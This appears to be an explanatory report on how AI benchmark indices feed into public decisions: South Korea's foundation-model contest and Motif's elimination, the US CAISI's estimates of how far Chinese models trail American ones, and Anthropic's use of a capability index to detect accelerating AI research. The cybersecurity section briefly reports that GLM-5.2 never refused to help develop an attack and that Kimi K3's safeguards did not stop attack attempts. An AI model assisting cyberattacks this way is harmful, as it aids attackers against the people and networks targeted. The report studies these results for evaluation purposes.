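A better test would compare companies' scores before and after they became customers with the scores of companies that never paid. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their ratings, and researchers have linked consulting contracts to higher places in a university ranking. Running this test for AI would require a list of customers with dates and amounts, which none of the three index makers publishes in full. A regulator could ask for such a list before citing an index in a rule.

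## South Korea's national model contest: an index score that counted toward state funding

In August 2026, the South Korean government used the Intelligence Index to help decide which AI developers would keep their state-funded computing power. The index counted for 25 of 100 points. Motif Technologies, a startup, had by far the best index score but finished last overall and lost its support.

### From five teams to three

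The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign lab, with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry ran the project as a contest, with an elimination round about every six months and two winners at the end. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million.

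Most of the support was computing power and data. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three of the five teams and spent about $45 million on data. The other two teams, SK Telecom and Naver, owned the chips. For the third round, officials estimated that six months of rented chips would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to Kim Hyun-ah (2026, *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*). That is more than the $17 million Motif had raised from investors.

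The contest had already produced one dispute before Motif joined. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated the last-placed team, the game company NC's AI unit, as planned. It also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry had been unclear about which outside components it allowed, and decided only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry then held an extra selection to fill the empty place and chose Motif, which had fewer than 30 employees.

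### First on the index, last overall

For the second round, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four remaining models. Motif 3 scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the index, ahead of Upstage's model with 37, SK Telecom's with 35 and LG AI Research's with 31. It led the other three on six of the index's nine benchmarks.

The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, ran a separate benchmark covering seven areas, including mathematics, safety and Korean. In the human part of the evaluation, ten outside experts graded each team's strategy, results and likely impact, and 49 professional users and 185 members of the public tried the models, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*.

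The ministry eventually published all the scores, which Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *베일 벗은 독파모 AI 평가 점수...전문가·국민 평가가 승패 갈랐다*, reported as follows:

| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
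| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** | **4.8** |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, which took the last available place in the next round. Motif would still have come last if the ministry had left out any one group of judges (experts, professional users or the public), though without the professional users it would have been only 0.3 points behind. If the ministry had left out both the professional users and the public, LG would have come last, with 50.1 points to Motif's 51.7.

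The choice of benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot for LG. In the first round, when the teams had agreed on some benchmarks and proposed others themselves, LG led the benchmark scores with 33.6 of 40 points, as Seo (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. It later came last of four on the Intelligence Index, though the two results aren't directly comparable because LG had entered a newer model by then and faced a different set of competitors.

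### A 16-point lead worth 4 points

The ministry appears to have divided each index score by four, so that 100 on the index would earn the full 25 points. Motif's 47 would then earn 11.75 points, and the official figure of 11.9 probably differs because the index score was rounded. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth about 4 points in the contest.

Motif complained that this made its lead too small, but the index still separated the teams more than any other row in the table did. The experts could award the most points, 35, but their scores were so close together that they affected the ranking less than the 49 professional users' scores did.

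A different rule for converting index scores into points could have changed who was cut, even if the index had still counted for 25 points. The first row below is official. The other three are this reference's approximate calculations from the rounded index scores.

| How index scores become contest points | Motif | Upstage | SK Telecom | LG | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by four | 65.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | Motif |
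| 25 points for an index score of 63, others in proportion | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 73.5 | Motif |
| 25 points for the best of the four, others in proportion | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 | LG |
| 25 points for the best of the four, 0 for the worst | 78.9 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 61.2 | LG |

The second row uses the August score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the standard. That would have suited a project that aims to catch up with the world's best models, and it would have shown how far the teams were behind them. Motif had reached about 75% of Claude's score and LG about half. Motif would still have lost under this standard, but by less than a point. If an index score of 55 or lower had been enough for full marks, LG would have been eliminated instead.

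The last row uses the min-max method, which stretches the four scores to fill the whole range. Under this method, Motif would have won by nine points instead of finishing last. Its flaw is that the best and worst teams would be 25 points apart even if their index scores differed by a single point. It would also have made gaming the index much more rewarding, because with a 16-point gap between the best and worst index scores, each index point would have been worth about 1.6 contest points, six times as much as under the ministry's rule.

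Lee Seung-hyun (2026), in the column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defends the smaller gap as a sensible correction because nobody knows exactly what a difference of 16 index points means. That is a good argument for giving the index a modest share, but a weaker one for this rule, which divides every gap by four however reliable the measurement is.

The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them in advance. The 25-point share attracted more attention than how the ministry converted the scores. But in *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, a column published on the day of the result, Kim Hyun-ah called on the ministry to disclose its conversion method.

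### The training data

Motif's index score was controversial even before the result. Kim Hyun-ah's *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* (2026) reported that Motif had acknowledged buying training data related to the index. SK Telecom and LG had not bought any. Motif denied cramming for the test and pointed out that it had also scored well in categories for which it didn't need the data.

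AfterQuery, an American company, looks for weaknesses in AI models and sells data and training methods to fix them. On LinkedIn, it called itself Motif 3's "sole data partner" and advertised the model's results on several benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the index at the time, and a third had been in an earlier version, according to Seo (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*. AfterQuery had reportedly approached other teams in the contest too.

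Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that a generally useful model must carry out many kinds of agentic tasks and needs data to learn them. He said that if the benchmark scores rose by a point or two, it was because the model had become a better agent.

Both sides could be partly right. Practice can make a model better at real work and still raise its score more than its ability, especially when the practice tasks closely resemble the test. Agentic and coding benchmarks made up 58% of the index, so the data would have had to raise Motif's scores on them by about 17 percentage points on average to explain its whole ten-point lead over Upstage. That would be a large gain, but Singh and colleagues achieved a larger one on Arena-style questions by training a small model on Arena data. Critics in the industry asked Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration,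 which would be the most direct way to see how much the data raised them.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (training so narrow that a model does well on the test but not on similar tasks). The ministry accepted the finding and said the controversy had not affected the evaluation.

This finding is useful, but Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which can't reveal exactly how its developer trained it, as an industry source told Seo in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (2026). The company was also judging whether someone had gamed its own index, so it had some stake in the answer. For more certainty, the ministry could have inspected the training data or had the NIA write new tasks of the same kind.

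Any effect on the contest was small. Motif lost, and even if the data had raised its index score by ten points, that would have added only 2.5 contest points.

### Three releases of scores and a failed challenge

On 18 August, the ministry named the three surviving teams but not the leaders in each category. It said publishing the leaders after the first round had given them more recognition than their scores justified and had risked stigmatising the others. Officials called Motif's technology world-class but said the team was eliminated because it scored lower on usability and practicality.

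After criticism that a publicly funded contest should be more open, the ministry published the top score in each category on 20 August. It released the full table a week later, on the day Motif announced a formal challenge. The other teams had agreed to the release.

Motif had at first accepted the result. Financial News' *Motif, despite ranking first in AAII, was eliminated* (2026) reports that the company changed its mind because the ministry had described it as strong mainly on the index and had talked about giving benchmarks less weight in the next round. Motif seems to have worried that customers would conclude its model was hard to use. It asked for detailed scores, the reasons for them and a review, but said it would not return to the contest whatever the outcome.

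One of its complaints was that users knew which company had made each model, which could have favoured famous names like LG and SK Telecom. The ministry had decided against blind testing because users can often identify a model by asking it the right questions, according to *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026). That problem is real, but the ministry could have discarded conversations that revealed a model's identity, as Arena does.

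Users gave Motif 4.8 points fewer than LG, which led Motif by 3.2 points overall. Brand bias would therefore have had to account for two-thirds of the gap in user scores to have changed the result. A general preference for big companies probably wasn't that strong, because Upstage, also a startup, got 18.1 points from users, only 0.8 fewer than LG.

The experts' scores are harder to assess. Kan and colleagues complain that criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact" are vague and favour large companies. They also heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. This concern is odd because the contest required teams to publish their technology.

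After the full scores were released, Motif questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and what standards they had used. In Jang, Kim and Lee's *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (2026), a representative of one rival team said that all four teams had agreed on the criteria over several meetings, and that naming the experts would make it impossible for them to serve again. But another agreed with Motif that the expert scoring was opaque.

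The ministry dismissed the challenge on 10 September. Its letter reportedly gave no reasons, but the ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately (Kim Dong-won, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, 2026). Officials had said the review would focus on procedural unfairness, so it was unlikely to settle whether the scoring suited the project's aims.

### Base ability or usefulness in Korean

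The main argument for Motif is that the project was supposed to produce a strong foundation model, a general model that others can adapt for many purposes. Developers can improve its interface and connect it to other software later, but they can't easily make a weak model strong. Kim Hyun-ah adds that a startup with about 30 people had little chance of matching large companies on customers and distribution. In this view, the state should have recognised Motif's unusual technical talent and helped it in those areas. Kan and colleagues largely agree and call Motif's last place "baffling". In their experience, a gap of ten or more points on the index has almost always meant a large improvement in capability.

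The other side argues that Korea was paying for a model that Koreans would use. Lee Seung-hyun points out that the Intelligence Index tested models only in English, and that much of what users notice is itself technical, such as how often a model invents facts or whether it can recover from a mistake during a long task. Motif 3 had visible problems in Korean. In July, a public test version garbled a line of the national anthem and mixed meaningless English words into the lyrics. Upstage's test version also got the anthem wrong, inventing a fourth verse. Lim conceded that Motif had too little Korean data and had put global competitiveness first.

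But the NIA benchmark gives little support to the Korean-language argument. Motif came last, only 0.1 points behind LG and 0.7 behind the leader. Korean was just one of the benchmark's seven areas, so the average could easily have hidden a serious weakness in it. The ministry's composite score thus had the same problem as the index. If the ministry wanted models that were good at Korean, a separate Korean score with a minimum standard would have tested for that much more directly.

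Lee Seung-hyun's strongest argument is that if the index alone had decided the contest, every team would have spent the next six months working on it, and the state would have paid them to climb the leaderboard of a private company in San Francisco. Lee would limit such an index to 20 or 30% of the score, or use it only as a pass mark. The data dispute suggests this worry is realistic, since a 25% share was enough to attract a company offering to raise teams' scores.

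Giving benchmarks less weight wouldn't necessarily help, though. One of Motif's rivals warned that it would give more weight to the experts' scores, which outsiders understand least. Lee also thinks ten experts are too few to control 35 points, and would replace impressions of usability with success rates on tasks that others can repeat.

### A different index within weeks

On 4 September, 17 days after the result, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index that the ministry had used. The new version gave more weight to private tests, which looked in Korea like a response to the Motif affair. George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, denied this in an interview with Jang (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. He said that the company had been increasing the share of private tests for some time and used the same method for every model. The interview followed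 an event in Seoul held by LG, a contestant, where Cameron was a guest. There is no sign that this affected the index, but an index maker whose scores count in a public contest would do better to avoid appearing at contestants' events.

In October, no model already available for download scored above 32 on version 5 of the index. Motif had released Motif 3's weights in July, so if Artificial Analysis tested the model on that version, its score fell from 47 to 32 or less. Under the August conversion rule, a score of 32 would earn 8 points instead of 11.9.

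Harder tests also reduce the index's influence under that rule, even if its official share stays the same. If new tests lowered every score by a third, the 16-point gap between Motif and LG would shrink to about 11, which would be worth less than 3 contest points. A ministry that uses the index in several rounds therefore has to specify the version and reconsider the conversion for each round.

The ministry plans to work with Artificial Analysis again in the third round, which will choose among LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (Seo, 2026) reports that the ministry has also promised a "moving target", with criteria that it will set together with the companies. Changing the criteria would let the ministry keep up with developments in AI, but would also make it easier for losing teams to claim that the rules had changed to suit someone else.

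By the end of September, the project was under review. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said that its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and the government was considering a separate company to build a frontier model. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Bae still promised to complete the third round as planned. Much more money may depend on the next contest, because the government has proposed putting 4.7 trillion won into frontier models, about 40 times the estimated cost of chips for the three surviving teams in the third round.

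### Three more notable models

The ministry has also tried to correct an index that ranks Korea itself. On 13 April 2026, Stanford University published its annual AI Index, which counts the "notable" models each country released in the previous year. It listed five for South Korea. The ministry asked Stanford to check again, and ten days later it announced that Stanford would raise the number to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

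The eight include one model from each of the contest's five original teams. The ministry had eliminated two of those teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January. It presented the new count as global recognition of the performance of Korean models, although a count is weak evidence of how good the models are. Korea stayed third as its count rose from five to eight, far behind the United States with 50 and China with 30.

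Stanford may well have missed models that met its criteria, in which case the correction made the index more accurate. But the count depends partly on which governments check it and ask for changes. Countries further down the list have even more reason to ask, because three extra models could move them up several places.

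## The US government's own index of Chinese models

The US government calculates its own index scores, whereas South Korea commissioned its scores from a private company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, produces the US scores and uses them mainly to measure how far China's best models trail America's. In May 2026 it estimated the lag at about eight months, while other estimates from the same year are as low as three.

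### From separate scores to a single scale

CAISI's first evaluations of Chinese models had no overall score. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed separate findings on performance, cost, security and censorship in its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In December, CAISI published eight capability scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, again without combining them.

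CAISI (2026) introduced the single scale in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It fitted the scale to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks using item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. Unlike Epoch AI, CAISI uses results on individual tasks. It also uses the simplest version of the method, in which tasks differ in difficulty but not in slope.

Statistics determined some of the weighting, but CAISI also chose to give equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The published results for V4 include three mathematics tests and one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

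Two of the nine benchmarks in those results were private. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The table compares V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the last column shows GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4's.

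| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
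| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

Both models scored at least 96% on the other two mathematics tests. V4 was close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests but far behind on the two private ones and on hacking challenges. The hacking score is partly an estimate because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

### Converting points into odds and months

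On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points means roughly three times the odds of solving a task, and 400 points means ten times. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

$$10^{(1260-800)/400}=10^{1.15}\approx 14$$

If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 999 points, has about three times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, but the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points.

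The ratio of 14 is much higher than any in the table. One reason is that benchmark averages include tasks that both models almost always solve or almost always fail, which hides part of the gap on the tasks in between. That probably can't explain ratios as low as 1.3, so the gap does seem to differ between domains. A government worried about hacking would learn more from the cybersecurity results than from the overall score.

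To convert points to months, CAISI drew trend lines through the best models of each country and measured the time between them. V4 was also about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4, so the American frontier had gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. V4's score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that pace. But this margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which CAISI changed two months later.

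### Two more models, with different tests

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, which implies a lag of about six months. On a separate cybersecurity scale, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of only about four months. CAISI also added confidence bands around its trend lines to show which other straight-line trends were compatible with the data.

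China's apparent two-month gain since V4 probably comes in part from a change of tests. CAISI had matched V4 with GPT-5 and now matched GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer. But the overall scale, which now used 15 benchmarks, no longer included abstract reasoning, on which V4 had done badly. On the eight benchmarks with results for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 beat V4 by 7 percentage points on hacking challenges, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on the rest.

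The test set-up also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size would be enough to move a model from the top of the rankings on such a test to the middle.

The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month was much narrower. CAISI conducted it with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) a week after the model's release, and it covered only cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI and UK AISI could run. They estimated K3's position on the cyber scale from a single benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, so its confidence interval was wider than those of other models.

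ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from a known weakness in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. The institutes did not name those American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Even with so few tasks, zero successes suggests a true success rate below about 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on this skill.

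K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The simulation had no defenders, so the results are better evidence about weakly protected networks than about well-run ones.

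UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report earlier in July had scored it at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither text explains the difference, though it's small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

### Three months or eight?

Several other organisations have estimated the lag. DeepSeek's paper on V4 puts it at "approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months for open-weight models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models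 on 3 December.

| Source | Date (2026) | Models | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Standard reasoning tests | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, with private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall scale without abstract reasoning | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
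| Epoch AI | October | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | About 3 months |

Only the first two rows describe the same model at the same time, so their disagreement comes from the method. The disagreement is also smaller than CAISI's account suggests. CAISI says that DeepSeek's published scores would put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself compared V4 with models released roughly half a year earlier, so the upper end of the company's estimate is about two months from CAISI's.

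CAISI's eight-month lag and Raschka's three-month lag are much harder to compare. They describe different models half a year apart, and the Progress Index uses different tests. CAISI also compares countries, while Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The shorter lag for Kimi therefore isn't evidence that either organisation made a mistake or that China gained five months.

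Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity can be longer or shorter than estimates of the general lag. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity in October was longer than Raschka's general estimate in December, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

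The same data can give more than one estimate of a gap in months. Mozilla's 4.4 months corresponds to closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they had been at the open models' current level 4.4 months earlier. Open models were doubling theirs every 3.9 months, so at that pace they would reach the current closed level in about 3.1 months. A government planning its defences probably wants the second figure, because it estimates how long the current advantage might last.

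Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. V4 scores 90% on GPQA Diamond, about 6% below GPT-5.5's 96%, but it gets two and a half times as many questions wrong. As models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap between them shrinks towards zero, whether or not the weaker model has caught up on harder work.

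### Can outsiders trust the scale?

CAISI's finding that American models are ahead is based partly on PortBench, a test that only the US government can run, so outsiders have to take those scores on trust. But V4 was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from another organisation's hacking challenges and describes as public.

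CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. It also ran the open-weight models on its own servers, so the developers could not give CAISI a special version. In May it promised a fuller account of its statistical method, but the explanation in the July report is still no more than a page long. Without the task-level results, outsiders can't check how much the lag would change if CAISI left out PortBench or weighted the domains differently.

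Other criticism concerns comparisons over time. CAISI's method links older tests with newer ones, which partly avoids the problem that Cloutier and colleagues see in fixed sets of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* overstated the evidence by saying that CAISI had found a widening gap. CAISI wrote that the United States tends to lead by roughly eight months, and its GLM-5.2 result two months later doesn't suggest that the lead was growing.

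CAISI tested the leading American models with system-level safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. This is the right comparison for a race between countries, but it overstates the American models' advantage for criminals, since the public can only use those models with safeguards on. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an attack, and K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting one. A Chinese model that is months behind could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better American model that refuses.

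### A score that supported opposite policies

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". WIRED reported that in July 2026 Lutnick posted on X that his department's team had found Kimi K3 worse than the leading American models in key tests. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar but still advised the president, agreed and wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

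Lutnick was right about the tests, but they covered only cybersecurity, and CAISI and UK AISI had called the results preliminary. They had also found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the leading open-weight model in that field. Sacks wanted a hands-off policy towards Chinese open-weight models, so he saw an American lead as a reason to stay calm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening Chinese labs with sanctions for training on the outputs of American models, and no one could tell from the score which of them was right.

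There is little sign that any decision has rested on a CAISI score alone. Six days after the K3 assessment, Republican senator Cotton wrote to Lutnick calling for strict chip-export controls and a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). The letter cited news articles and outside reports but no CAISI evaluation. The Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. None of the officials' statements or letters described here links a chip-export or procurement decision to a CAISI score.

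CAISI's tests of American models seem to have had little effect on policy either. CAISI had apparently done its testing days before the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that those evaluations hardly influenced the outcome, which depended more on rival officials' access to the president.

A different government test could come closer to an automatic trigger. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities. The three also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research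 on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but also to show that a score is wrong. The stakes are limited for now because the order's early-access arrangement for new models is voluntary.

### An index maker that answers to politicians

A government can get access that private index makers usually can't. American developers let CAISI evaluate versions of their models that lack system-level safeguards, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can also work with the intelligence agencies and doesn't depend on AI labs as customers. Congress can demand explanations from CAISI more easily than from a company that sells benchmark data.

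But the government has a large stake in the result. CAISI says its tasks include representing American interests abroad and helping to secure American dominance of international standards, which gives it a reason to find American models ahead. It might also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress if it wanted more money or stricter export controls, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious.

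The published numbers don't look heavily biased. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 is at the high end of the estimates, but its GLM-5.2 cyber result implies four months, which is at the low end. The joint work with UK AISI provides some outside scrutiny, though Britain is a close ally and the two institutes share research.

Political control over publication worries me less in any single score than in the series as a whole.

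In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July, but without results on censorship, which CAISI had published for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a letter (Khanna, 2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China asked Lutnick to explain the blocked reports and the missing results. Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. A government can distort the overall picture by choosing which results to publish, even if it doesn't change any scores.

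CAISI is also small and unstable. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the unit harder to abolish. But if the scale is to carry legal weight, requiring CAISI to publish every completed evaluation, along with the task-level results for the public benchmarks, would probably improve its credibility more than the extra $5 million would.

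## Anthropic's safety framework: an index as a sign of faster progress

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, which its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), treats as a potential danger. If Anthropic's models start improving faster than before, the company has to work out why, but no index score triggers anything under the policy. The models started improving faster in April 2026, and people were still arguing about the reason in November.

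### What the policy asks

A model crosses the RSP's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, such as a doubling, by automating AI research. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI development speeds itself up.

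In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In a survey, technical staff put the productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average. Because testing new ideas also takes computing power, Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the rate of progress is proportional to a constant power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

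The RSP also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports on its models. Since version 3.2, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of those reports. Anthropic says it can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic says it looks at the overall pace of progress because AI can't be causing an acceleration if there isn't one. An acceleration wouldn't prove that AI caused it, since more staff, better tools or more computing power could also raise the pace.

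A steady trend in the index does not rule out that AI is speeding up research, because AI might be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, for instance if new ideas are getting harder to find. In September, Anthropic said that using recent models internally had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress.

Anthropic turned to the trend partly because passing its dedicated tests no longer showed how close a model was to replacing a researcher. On one of them, Mythos Preview made a piece of code run 399 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

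### Measuring the bend

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both.

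Anthropic looks for an acceleration by taking each of its models' highest score across effort settings and keeping only the models that set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

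The range is wide because a single jump looks steeper over a shorter period. If the later line runs from the old trend at the breakpoint to the newest model, then

$$\text{slope ratio}=1+\frac{\text{points above the old trend}}{\text{old points per year}\times\text{years since the breakpoint}}$$

Anthropic later estimated the old trend at about 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. The ratio of the new pace to the old is 3.6 if the breakpoint is two months before Mythos Preview and 1.9 if it is six months before. In both cases the jump equals about five months of progress at the old pace, which seems a more useful way to describe it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same jump, also describes it in months of progress.

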